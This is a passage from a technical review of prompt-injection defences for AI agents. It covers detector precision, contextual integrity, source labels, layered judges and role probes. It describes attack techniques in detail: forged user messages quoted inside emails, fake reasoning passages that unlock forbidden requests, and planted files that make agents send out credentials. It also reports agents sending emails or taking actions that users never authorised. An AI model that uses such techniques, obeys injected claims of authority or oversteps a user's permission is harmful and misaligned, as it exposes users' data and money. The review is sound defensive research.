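where *r* is recall, *f* is the false positive rate and *π* is the share of messages that are attacks. With the invented figures used earlier, *r* = 0.9, *f* = 0.01 and *π* = 0.001, precision is about 8%. For half of the flags to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or one harmless message in 1,100. *PIDS-Bench* reports the same effect with measured error rates. Precision was 89.3% when one prompt in ten was an attack, but 7.0% when one in a thousand was.

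Raising the threshold may not help much. When *PIDS-Bench* tested one detector on harmless prompts that resembled attacks, 32.1% of them received attack scores of 0.9 or higher. A threshold high enough to let these prompts through would also let many attacks through.

Companies therefore often use a fast classifier to choose which messages get a slower second check. In the invented example, the classifier would flag 90 attacks and 999 harmless messages out of 100,000, so only 1,089 would need the second check. If the second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 81 attacks and about ten harmless messages, for a precision of 89%. Recall would fall from 90% to 81%. Two checks that rely on similar cues tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain in precision is likely to be smaller.

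Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, tested a version of this arrangement at eBay. A fast model allowed or blocked the clear cases and sent the doubtful ones to a reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The system missed fewer than 1% of attacks only when the fast model sent the reviewer more than 91.8% of the inputs, and at that level the system blocked over 40% of the harmless ones. The researchers had set the reviewer to prioritize catching attacks over almost everything else, and 88% of the test inputs were attacks, so ordinary traffic would give different figures. But sending doubtful cases to a reviewer saves little work if the first model is often confidently wrong.

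### Contextual integrity

A classifier that reads only an email lacks information about what the recipient asked the assistant to do. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that this information is essential, drawing on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Her theory, contextual integrity, holds that sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting. For example, a laboratory can properly send a patient's test results to a doctor, but it can't properly send the same results to the patient's employer.

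The theory describes each flow of information by five parameters. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend them from sharing information to taking actions. Applied to the refund email, they look like this:

| Parameter | Question | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | The employee, or someone posing as the employee |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The owner of the account to be paid |
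| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The company, which would lose the money |
| Information type | What data or action does the request involve? | A payment |
| Transmission principle | On what authority may it happen? | The department head's approval, and the user's instruction to handle refunds |

In this framework, an attack usually supplies a false value for one parameter. A forged approval, for example, gives a false transmission principle. An agent that gets all five parameters right must still judge whether the action is legitimate, for instance whether it serves the user's interests. An attacker can target this judgment instead by inventing a story about an important client who is about to leave.

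### What the agents did with the emails

The earlier test on the paired emails measured whether classifiers could spot a false claim of authority. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also gave the emails to a working assistant and varied what the user had asked for. In one pair, a contracts department sends a draft supplier agreement. In one version, the department says that company policy has pre-authorised the assistant to send acknowledgments, and in the other it says only that an automated reply would be fine. The assistant was supposed to reply if the user had asked it to confirm receipt of contracts, but not if the user had asked only for a summary of their legal email.

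The researchers compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

| Model | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, false authority | Reply permitted, neutral email | Reply permitted, false authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

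The false claim made little difference, adding only three or four percentage points when the user wanted a summary. Both models often sent emails the user hadn't asked for, which was a bigger problem. SecAlign did so more often than the model it was built from, possibly because its training taught it to resist the typical wording of attacks but not to respect the limits of a request. The set-up also encouraged sending, because the assistant's standing instructions were to act on its own when appropriate and not to ask the user first.

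SecAlign looks much better in Li and colleagues' tests, where it completed 55.0% of tasks and let through 9.0% of attacks. Those tasks reward an agent for acting on outside text, whereas the email test penalises it for doing so without permission. A single score for resistance to injection would hide this difference.

An assistant can also treat permission for one request as permission for another. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this in 100 scenarios in which nobody tried to deceive the assistant. In each, a colleague forwarded an outsider's email and made two requests. The assistant had permission for one, such as creating a ticket, but not for the other, which was to write to the outsider. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%.

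More context helped in another experiment, which used 300 conversations. A user gave a colleague permission to make one kind of request, and the colleague later made a request that the permission didn't cover. With no earlier requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 29.9% of the time. After one to ten legitimate requests, it complied 7.0% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell less, from 32.2% to 24.2%, as did GPT-5.4's, from 36.2% to 24.5%. All three still carried out more than 90% of the legitimate requests.

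Attackers can fake context too. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to trick another copy into sending a reply that its user had not authorised. The attacker could revise each email up to 15 times, in three separate runs, using feedback on what had gone wrong. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Its most effective method was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it lower down in the email, which the assistant then treated as the user's own words. A record of where each part of the text came from would have exposed the forgery, because the supposed instruction arrived inside an outsider's email. Judging content in context therefore still requires some information about where the content came from.

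### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. An attacker can always claim something that would make the action appropriate if it were true, and a defender who ignores all such claims will also ignore the true ones. Getting the facts about sender and authority right is not enough either, because the attacker can still invent a good reason to act.

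The paper's appendix states this as the theorem behind the refund example. When a genuine case and a forged one look identical to the agent, its error rates on the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. An agent that always responds to the same evidence in the same way is certain to be wrong in one of the two cases.

The proof is correct, but it supports neither side of the debate. It makes no assumption about how the agent decides, so it applies equally to classifiers, source rules and human reviewers. A source label is part of what the agent observes. If a genuine approval and a forged one both come from the department head's account, they have the same label and a source rule must treat them alike. If they come from different accounts, the label distinguishes them and the theorem no longer applies.

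The theorem also covers only situations that look exactly alike, but it extends easily to situations that differ. Let *d* be the total variation distance between the distributions of evidence that the two situations produce. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The two error rates must then add up to at least 1 − *d*. Anything that increases *d* lowers this limit, whether a reliable label, an odd detail in the wording or a record of past payments. Judging content and tracking sources can therefore both help, and can help more together if they pick up different evidence.

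The theorem also does not account for how much the errors matter. Suppose that, given the evidence, an approval has probability *q* of being forged. Paying a forged claim loses the company *L*, and refusing a genuine one costs it *c*. Paying is better on average if *qL* < (1 − *q*)*c*. If one approval in 200 is forged and a wrongful refusal costs $10 in staff time, the assistant should pay refunds of up to about $2,000 and hold larger ones. Fraudsters who learned the limit would send more claims just below it, so *q* would rise and the company would have to lower the limit. Even so, a company can accept a rule that is sometimes wrong if the rule limits its losses.

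Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that whether indistinguishable cases must exist depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker controls. They don't prove that such cases must exist, and they accept that a trusted verifier who correctly says whether the action is appropriate would remove the problem. They expect it to persist because attackers can invent endlessly varied claims, while each method of verification covers only some of them.

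Asking the user is an effective defense against many of the attacks in their own experiments. These attacks are emails that falsely claim that the user, or a policy binding the user's assistant, has permitted a reply. The user can say whether the assistant should send one, but the assistant's instructions told it not to ask. Li and colleagues also told their agents not to request confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask were failing tasks. Both sets of results therefore come from agents that couldn't consult a person.

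Asking the user doesn't always help. The user may not know whether the department head approved the refund and may have to ask someone else, and people who see too many questions stop reading them. But these are practical limits that depend on the task. The argument rules out an agent that acts entirely on its own, cannot check the claims it receives, and still makes no mistakes.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from attacks on the company's own products. It says that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering (manipulating people), and that filters usually miss the fully developed ones. It compares spotting these attacks to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party information it learned in a conversation, a separate safeguard can either block the transfer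 or show the user the information and ask for confirmation.

### Showing the judge what the user asked for

The case for judging content in context is strongest when the judge sees the user's instructions as well as the outside text. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) offers the useful principle that outside information may fill in the details of what the user has authorised but can't create new authority. An email can supply the name and amount if the user asked the assistant to pay approved refunds, but it can't justify a payment if the user asked only for a summary. The judge can apply this principle without knowing whether the approval is genuine.

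*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside text into three classes: instructions that conflict with the user's task, instructions that support it, and text with no instructions. It classifies the text by measuring how strongly the model draws on the user's request when processing it. For example, a writing assistant may call a grammar tool that replies "use active voice for clarity". Many detectors would flag this reply as an instruction, although it helps with the user's task. The three-class detector caught conflicting instructions better than a version trained only to separate them from all other text. It would still struggle with a forged refund approval, which supports the task of paying approved refunds as well as a real one does.

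Showing a judge the user's request doesn't guarantee better results. Liu gave two general-purpose language models the request along with each tool output. At a 1% false positive rate, these judges caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on AgentDojo and τ-bench, a customer service simulation. Horizon-Labs' much smaller classifier caught 82% and 100% respectively without seeing the request. The judges were small, older models, and most of the attacks were obvious commands, which suit a specialised classifier, so the test doesn't show how well a stronger judge would handle false claims of permission.

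The judge's accuracy also depends on how its instructions are worded. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested four versions of the instructions on the same prompts. Detection of attacks hidden in outside text ranged from 11% to 93%, and false positives rose from 1.4% to 18.9%. The version that caught the most attacks also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails from BIPIA.

Users also seldom spell out what they allow. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a request such as "triage these tickets" states a goal but not which operations or recipients are permitted. Agents can overstep what a user allows even without an attack. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collects 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded a well-meaning user's instructions. Drawing on these cases and earlier research, it lists 14 kinds of pressure that can lead an agent to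 do so, 12 of which arise in ordinary work.

Vague requests also make attacks easier. OpenAI describes an email claiming the assistant had "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles and submit an employee's details to an outside address. The attack worked half the time when the user had asked for deep research on the day's emails and told the assistant to check every source about a new employee process. According to The Decoder, OpenAI advises users to give explicit instructions instead of telling an agent to review their email and do whatever is needed. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test with two requests in one email suggests that explicit instructions can help a great deal. When the user added that writing to outsiders required approval, violations fell from 65% to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models.

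## The case for a narrow judge inside source rules

Source rules are hard to defeat with persuasive wording, but they block a lot of work that depends on outside text. Content judges can allow that work, but they have to read text that an attacker may have written. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, a position paper led by NVIDIA researchers, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) argue that a system should use both, with fixed rules limiting what a model-based judge can see and decide.

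Their design separates the plan, which describes how the agent will do the task, from the policy, which says what the agent is allowed to do. It has four working parts:

1. The orchestrator, usually a language model, turns the user's request into a plan and a policy.
2. The approver, usually another language model, checks them and can ask the user about anything unclear.
3. The executor, also usually a language model, turns the plan into a concrete action, such as a tool call.
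4. The policy enforcer allows or blocks the action. Ordinary code can do this if the policy is precise enough, and otherwise a model or a person has to.

The result of each action goes back to the orchestrator, which may propose a new plan or policy. The approver then has to work out whether the change helps the user or an attacker.

### Why plans and policies have to change

Xiang and colleagues' first position is that general-purpose agents need this loop. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and plot them. The service replies that the address in the plan no longer exists, because a newer one has replaced it. A useful agent would look up the new address, but an agent with a fixed plan, like CaMeL's, can only repeat the failed call. The planner could have included a branch for this error, but it couldn't have done so for debugging,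 because each repair changes what the next test failure looks like.

A policy written in advance can also be wrong. Xiang and colleagues discuss a payment rule from CaMeL that requires the recipient to come from the user. The rule is too strict if the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number is in the attached invoice. It is too lax if the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers and the agent looks up the price online. The recipient comes from the user, but a planted web page can inflate the amount.

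Existing benchmarks seldom reveal these problems. Xiang and colleagues cite Li and colleagues' finding that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need a change of plan or policy, so a system that failed all six would lose only about six percentage points. Most benchmark attacks also try to trigger an action unrelated to the user's task, whereas a subtler attacker could change a $100 payment the user wanted into a $1,000 one.

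### What the judge may see and decide

The second position is that some security decisions need a language model, because nobody can write a rule for every legitimate change of plan. Xiang and colleagues accept that attackers can manipulate such a judge, so they would keep raw outside text away from it. In the billing example, the judge would see a structured record of the steps so far and the proposed change of address. If the service's documentation contained a hidden instruction to approve everything, the judge would not see it.

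They suggest two ways to build this. In the first, the agent lists the instructions it intends to follow, and software traces each one to its source by matching the words. The system can then reject instructions from outside, ask the user about them, or give the judge a structured description of each. In the second, a model writes a small program to check a tool's response. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program might accept only digits from the matching cell of a table, so an instruction elsewhere on the page would have no effect. An attacker who controlled the table could still change the number.

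Hiding text also removes evidence. The total variation argument in the previous section shows that discarding information can never make a genuine case easier to distinguish from a forged one, so a perfect judge would do at least as well with the whole page. A narrow view helps only if it prevents more errors from manipulation than it causes through missing information. It also makes source records more important, because a judge that can't read the documentation must rely on them to determine whether the new billing address came from the company's own site.

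The third position is that some questions need a person even if the model is perfect. A request to summarise "urgent" emails leaves "urgent" undefined. A bug report may include instructions for a coding agent to download and run a script to reproduce the fault, which is relevant to the task but might run an attacker's code. Xiang and colleagues would like agents to learn their users' preferences and ask more of their questions at the start. They don't promise a formal guarantee, but aim to make low-effort attacks fail and to increase the effort a successful attack takes. The paper contains no experiments testing how well the design does this.

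### Agent-Sentry

Sequeira and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, tested a system of this general kind. It records whether each value in a tool call came from the user, a trusted tool or an untrusted one, then applies up to three checks:

1. A classifier trained on earlier runs estimates the probability that the action is malicious. It uses 17 features, such as which tools the agent has already called and what share of the values came from untrusted sources. The system allows the action if the score is below 0.33 and blocks it if the score is 0.66 or higher.
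2. Actions in between go to an allowlist of recipients, accounts and other sensitive values from earlier harmless runs. An action passes if its values are on the list and come from trusted sources.
3. A language model decides the remaining cases. It sees the user's request, the proposed action, the recorded sources and short excerpts of any untrusted text that supplied a value.

This judge receives more than Xiang and colleagues recommend, because the excerpts may contain the attacker's words. The system puts the excerpts between markers and instructs the judge to treat them only as data.

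One test case shows why the list alone isn't enough. In some runs the user had good reason to email Lily White, and in others an attacker wanted the agent to email her. A simple allowlist has to get one of these wrong. Agent-Sentry detected that her address had come from an untrusted source and passed the case to the judge, which blocked the email because the user had only asked to delete a calendar event.

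The main test replayed 5,380 recorded runs from seven agents, and 2,081 of those runs contained successful attacks. Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of the attacks and let through 96.4% of the harmless runs. The classifier settled 96.1% of the decisions, the allowlist 0.8%, and the judge the remaining 3.1%. The shopping agent often needs values from product pages, so 15.0% of its decisions reached the judge, and the results for that agent were weaker.

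The next table compares these figures with other versions and with the original tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, Li and colleagues' benchmark.

| Version and test | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All three checks, main test | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Judge alone, tuned instructions | 98.0% | 95.4% |
| Judge alone, untuned instructions | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| All three checks, original tasks not seen in training | 64.4% | 90.9% |
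| All three checks, trained partly on the original tasks | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| Same, with simple rules instead of the classifier | 87.1% | 93.2% |

With well-tuned instructions, the judge did about as well alone as the whole system. The case for the other two checks is therefore that they cut the average delay from 2.4 seconds per run to 0.073 seconds, and that most decisions no longer depend on the wording of the judge's instructions. They may also make the system harder to manipulate, but Sequeira and colleagues didn't test attacks designed against it. They tried three stock phrasings of the injected command, and the share blocked stayed between 90.8% and 92.3%.

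The classifier did worse on the original AgentDojo tasks because it had learned to treat actions as suspicious when all their values came from outside. In the main test, users usually gave at least one of those values themselves. But a typical AgentDojo request is to read a file and pay the bill in it, so the account number and the amount both come from an untrusted file. The classifier therefore repeated the main mistake of a strict source rule. The paper's summary reports much better figures for these tasks, with 95.1% of harmless runs allowed and 94.3% of attacks blocked, but that version used rules fitted to the same runs it was tested on.

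Even the error rates in the main result could be too high where attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand contained an attack, a system with those rates would stop about 37 harmless runs for every attack it blocked.

The design also has two gaps that Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge. The first is that the agent itself reports where each value came from, so an attack that misleads the agent could also corrupt the source record. Software checks whether a value supposedly copied from a trusted source appears there, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The second is that the judge looks for commands and claims of authority in text that should contain neither. A fake invoice that looks ordinary but gives the attacker's account number can pass, much like the forged refund approval.

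### AGATE and PROVISO

Two designs from autumn 2026 took opposite approaches. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) removes the language model from the decision. It checks who authorised an action and where its data came from. Authority can come only from the operator's settings or from a real approval event in the software that runs the agent. An approval covers one exact set of parameters and by default lasts 30 minutes and three uses. To track data, AGATE stores 12-character fragments of what the agent has read and searches for them in what the agent tries to send or write.

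This works well against false claims of permission. In one test, a planted memory file contained a claim that the user had approved refunds indefinitely. AGATE denied the refund call because no tools had been approved in advance and text in a file can't create an approval.

Tracking data by its wording worked less well. In a simulated mailbox, AGATE blocked a call because it contained text from a suspect source, but the agent then rewrote the parameters and a request to permanently delete emails went through. AGATE also denied at least one action in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios. Zhang and colleagues attributed five of the eight denials to legitimate reuse of a file's content and two to false matches on file names, while one applied the rule correctly. They didn't measure how many tasks failed as a result. A judge that assessed the purpose of each action might avoid both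 kinds of error, but nobody has yet added one to AGATE and compared the results.

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead builds source labels into a learned judge. It tags text as coming either from the user and the operator or from outside, then compares the agent's proposed action with an alternative, such as refusing or trying another approach. When a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to a named account, the agent may read the amount off the invoice, but it should take the payee only from the user's request. PROVISO has no built-in rule for this and has to learn the distinction from examples.

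On AgentDojo, 0.28% of attacks succeeded against PROVISO, and the agent completed 85.4% of its tasks while under attack. The figures for SecAlign were 3.46% and 83.4%. But in this test PROVISO received the outside text mixed into the two candidate runs, without its own label, so the result is little evidence either way about the value of source labels. PROVISO also needed to run both candidates in a copy of the environment before choosing, which is difficult when an action affects someone else's systems. Yan and colleagues trained it separately for each benchmark and didn't test attacks designed to defeat it.

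### Layers in commercial products

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all describe defences that combine fixed rules with content checks. The table sorts the main layers by what they examine. Many of the fixed rules concern where data is going or what the agent is allowed to access, not only where text came from.

| Product or company | Fixed limits on source, destination or access | Checks on content |
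|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome | Limits on which sites the agent may use, and on the links it may create | A classifier scans pages, and a critic compares each action with the user's goal |
| Google Workspace | Rules on links and on which tools may follow one another | Classifiers and language models look for injections |
| Anthropic | Sandboxes, network limits and tool permissions | Classifiers inspect tool results and proposed actions |
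| OpenAI | Sandboxes and link checks | Automated monitors look for injections |

All of them also train their models to resist injections and ask users to confirm certain actions. Training a model to distinguish trusted from untrusted instructions uses the source, but it depends on the model to obey.

Chrome's agent has the closest thing to a narrow judge. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a "User Alignment Critic" that can veto a proposed action. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content, so text on a page can't reach it directly. A related model, also shielded from web content, selects the sites relevant to the task, so a judge helps to set the source rule. Parker says the first version tracked only the sites where the agent could act, without a separate list of read-only sites. Berschadski (2026),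 in *Future Mode Part 2*, still lists the critic, the limits on sites and human approval as Chrome's three main protections.

OpenAI's approach assumes that an attacker needs both a source, meaning a way to influence the agent, and a sink, meaning an ability that can do damage, such as sending data to a stranger. A safeguard at the sink can work even if nobody recognised the attack at the source. OpenAI compares this to customer service, where a company expects customers to deceive its staff sometimes and so limits the refunds any one customer can receive. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* also advises users to limit what the agent can reach, for instance by browsing without logging in.

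Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of the company's coding agent approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. A sandbox cut requests by 84%. In the agent's "auto mode", a classifier approves commands. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* describes auto mode as two layers, one that scans incoming data for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. The article adds that Claude Opus 5's 0% attack success rate holds only with auto mode on.

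Two of Anthropic's incidents got past both source checks and content checks. In one, an internal exercise, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste in a prompt that told Claude to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so its source was trusted, and the classifiers had nothing unusual to catch. A limit on outgoing traffic would have blocked the transfer.

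In the other incident, a planted file contained instructions for Claude to upload documents to Anthropic's own service using the attacker's account key. The network rule allowed this because the service was on the approved list. Anthropic fixed it with a narrower rule that accepts only requests carrying the current session's token.

### Whether the weaknesses add up

Combining the two methods can also combine their weaknesses, to an extent that depends on how the checks are connected. If either check can block an action, an attack has to get past both, but either can wrongly block a harmless action. Suppose each check misses 5% of attacks and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions, and their errors are independent. Together they miss 0.25% of attacks but block 9.75% of harmless actions. The security gain is smaller if both checks trust the same stolen account.

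Agent-Sentry connects its checks differently, making an early decision to allow an action final. Suppose the first two checks wrongly allow a share *m* of attacks and pass a share *u* to the judge, which misses a share *j* of those it sees. The system then misses *m* + *uj* in total, which is at least *m* even if the judge is perfect.

Supporters of combining the methods reply that the rules settle the clear cases, so the judge has fewer decisions to make, less hostile text to read and a simpler question to answer. A company can then use a slower and better judge, or a person. But the cases left over are also the hardest, so a judge's accuracy on all cases may not predict its accuracy on these. Comparing Agent-Sentry's results with and without its judge doesn't show how well the judge did on its share. Without the judge, the system allowed 93.7% of the harmless runs that it could decide.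 The judge decided a further 3.1% of cases, and even getting all of them right could not have raised that figure to the reported 96.4%.

Two existing methods would help measure this directly. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, includes a judge that sees the task, the proposed action and a general policy, but not the injected text. Comparing this judge with a version that also sees the injected text would show whether hiding it helps. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) says that Google runs simulated attacks with and without a given defence to measure what that defence contributes.

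A fair test would give the same agent the same tasks, many of which require a change of plan, under four set-ups: source rules alone, a judge that reads everything, a narrow judge, and a narrow judge inside source rules. Attackers would adapt to each set-up separately, with the same number of attempts. The researchers would count completed tasks, successful attacks and interruptions to the user, and record the judge's errors on cases the rules leave open. The combination would justify its complexity if it completed more tasks than the rules alone and stopped more attacks than either judge alone, without interrupting the user more often. If the judge that reads everything resisted adaptive attacks as well as the narrow one, there would be little reason to hide the text from the judge.

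## Whether language models respect source labels

CaMeL and FIDES enforce source labels with ordinary software outside the model. Chat assistants also rely on simpler labels, which their software writes into the prompt for the model to act on. These labels protect users only if the model's behaviour depends on them. If the model instead goes by how the text sounds, an attacker can get around the labels by writing in a different style.

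### Role tags and the instruction hierarchy

A language model receives its instructions, the user's messages, its own earlier answers and any web pages or emails it opens as one stream of text. Users of early models marked the speakers by hand, typing words such as "User" and "Assistant" before each part. Developers later replaced these words with role tags, markers that software inserts around each part. The usual roles are system (instructions from the company running the model), user, assistant, the model's private reasoning, and tool (anything a tool returns). The refund email in the earlier example would arrive inside tool tags because the assistant fetched it with a tool.

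The receiving system writes these tags, so an outsider who can only supply text can't normally change them. But developers still have to train the model to treat the roles differently. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, proposed a way to do this that ranks system messages above user messages and user messages above tool output. They created examples of lower-ranking instructions and trained the model to follow those that agreed with higher-ranking ones and ignore those that conflicted.

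### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, uses a longer ranking. Fixed "root" rules come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, in that order, and then defaults that context can override. Tool outputs, file attachments and quoted text have no authority, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information. These rules date from October 2025, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to them in the updates of December 2025 and August 2026.

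A user can give authority to outside text, sometimes without saying so. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature usually wants it to follow the instruction files in the project. OpenAI lets the model judge how far this permission extends. An instruction file in the project folder probably deserves more trust than a text file in the user's downloads, and a random web page deserves none. The model should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask about those that may be intended but could do serious harm. This rule starts with the source but also requires the model to judge the content.

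Some text has no reliable label. If a user pastes in an article that ends with a request to forward private emails, the request appears inside the user's tags as if the user had written it. Under the Model Spec, the model should infer where the pasted text begins and ends and treat it as quoted. If an instruction's source is unclear, the model should ask before doing anything that could have serious consequences.

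Under the same rules, lower-ranking text can't change how the model interprets a higher-ranking rule, whether through a command, a moral appeal or an argument. Even a system message announcing a special testing mode can't switch off the root rules. But these rules don't settle the refund case, because the sentence about the department head's approval is a claim of fact, and a model that treats it as information still has to decide whether to believe it.

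Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on the model's judgment and less on fixed rules, but it handles outside instructions in much the same way. Claude takes instructions from its "principals": Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them but shouldn't follow them directly. It should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. It should also scrutinise requests to unlock restricted behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful, which makes sense because a forged request for caution usually does less harm.

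These documents describe goals. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully meet the spec, and that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons. The second problem is serious for source labels. A model may ignore a command on a web page because it registers that the text came from a tool, or because the command resembles attacks in its training data. Both give the same benchmark result, but a model that only recognises familiar attacks will fail when an attacker writes something new.

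### Text that sounds like the model's own reasoning

Ye and colleagues designed an attack to tell these explanations apart. It adds a passage that imitates the model's private reasoning and concludes that a forbidden request is allowed. The passage appears inside user or tool tags, so a model that relied on the tags would treat it as someone else's argument and could reject it if the argument was bad.

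Six OpenAI models, all with strong safety scores, complied with at most 4% of harmful requests when the requests came alone or with standard jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). With the forged reasoning, the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied more than 80% of the time, and the three GPT-5 models complied between 17% and 52% of the time. In another test, agents had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone succeeded at most 2% of the time, except with one small model (26%). Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

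Style seems to be the main reason the passages worked. Those with absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and those with plausible ones 63%, so the plausibility of the argument made little difference. When another model rewrote the passages in ordinary prose but kept the argument, average success fell from 61% to 10%. Changing only the sentence structure reduced it to 26%, and replacing a single common pair of words reduced it to 42%.

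### Role probes

To find out what happens inside the model, Ye and colleagues built role probes. These estimate, from the model's internal activity, which role it assigns to a piece of text. Training one takes three steps:

1. The researchers take passages of ordinary web text, with no conversation in them, and put an identical copy of each passage inside each kind of role tag.
2. They run the copies through the model and record its hidden state at every token. A hidden state is a long list of numbers, *h*, that represents the token in its context at one layer of the model.
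3. They fit a classifier that estimates the role *r* from *h*:

P(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ),

where the sum runs over all the roles, and training sets the weights *w* and *b*.

The copies contain the same words, so the classifier can't rely on wording and has to learn the trace that the tag leaves on the text inside it. The researchers can then apply the classifier to text whose style and tag don't match.

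The first test used a conversation about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% without any tags and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags. The next test put the users' messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags and compared the probe's readings with those for the correct tags.

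| Model | In user tags: read as user text | In tool tags: read as user text | In tool tags: read as tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Changing the tag lowered the readings by only 3 to 12 percentage points. If the tags determined the readings, the middle column would be close to zero.

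The readings also predict which attacks work. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attacks on an agent, keeping the hidden command the same and varying the text around it. Success rose from 2% in the group where the readings for the command looked least like user text to 70% in the group where they looked most like it. Some versions stated that the command came from the user. These made up 24% of all attacks, but all of the 5% with the most user-like readings. Stating a command's origin in plain text therefore had an effect inside the model similar to that of the real tag.

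Tokens further from the start of the prompt also registered less as system text, and inserting more system tags didn't help. This may explain why models follow long system prompts less reliably.

The evidence has some gaps. The probe finds a pattern of activity that tags and style both produce, but the model could also represent the tag separately in a way the probe doesn't detect. The link between the probe's readings and attack success is a correlation, although it held when the researchers controlled for the role each version declared. They probed only four open models, with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, which are well behind the best current ones. The forged reasoning worked on a wider range of models, including three from Chinese developers, on which it succeeded 74% to 92% of the time. Ye and colleagues expect newer models to learn to recognise it, but a model can do that without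 getting better at telling where text came from.

A developer can therefore label every piece of text correctly and still get little protection, because the model may be judging the text by its style. This fits the earlier experiment in which an assistant treated a forged message, quoted inside an outsider's email, as its user's own words. It also makes some good benchmark results harder to interpret. For example, Spotlighting's success on AgentDojo doesn't show whether the model relied on the marks around untrusted text or just recognised the attacks.

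Training models on more attacks helps up to a point, but Ye and colleagues argue that it also makes them distrust legitimate text. A model that can't distinguish forged reasoning from its own has to distrust both, and one that learns to distrust every request to upload a file will also distrust those from its user.

The probes might help with detection, because the software has the true tag and could raise an alarm when tool output reads like a user's message. Ye and colleagues leave this question open. An ordinary email from a colleague may also read like a user's message, so the alarm could have a high false positive rate.

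### Building the label into the model

A role tag is a few tokens at the edge of a passage that may be very long. Some researchers instead label every token with its source.

*ASIDE* (2025) separates instructions from data by changing their embeddings, the vectors that a model converts tokens into before processing them. It leaves the embeddings of instructions unchanged and rotates those of data by 90 degrees. In two dimensions, for example, the rotation would turn (3, 1) into (−1, 3). Rotation preserves the lengths of the data vectors and the angles between them, so words in the data keep their relationships to each other. The same word then has one embedding as an instruction and another as data, and an attacker can't switch between them by changing the wording.

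In tests on several Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, those with ASIDE's rotation separated instructions from data much better than the same kinds of model without it, and did about as well on ordinary tasks. Prompt injections also succeeded less often, although the training included no safety examples. The tests covered only single exchanges in which each passage was clearly either an instruction or data. The distinction is often less clear in an agent's work. For instance, a project's instruction file is tool output, but the user may want the agent to follow it.

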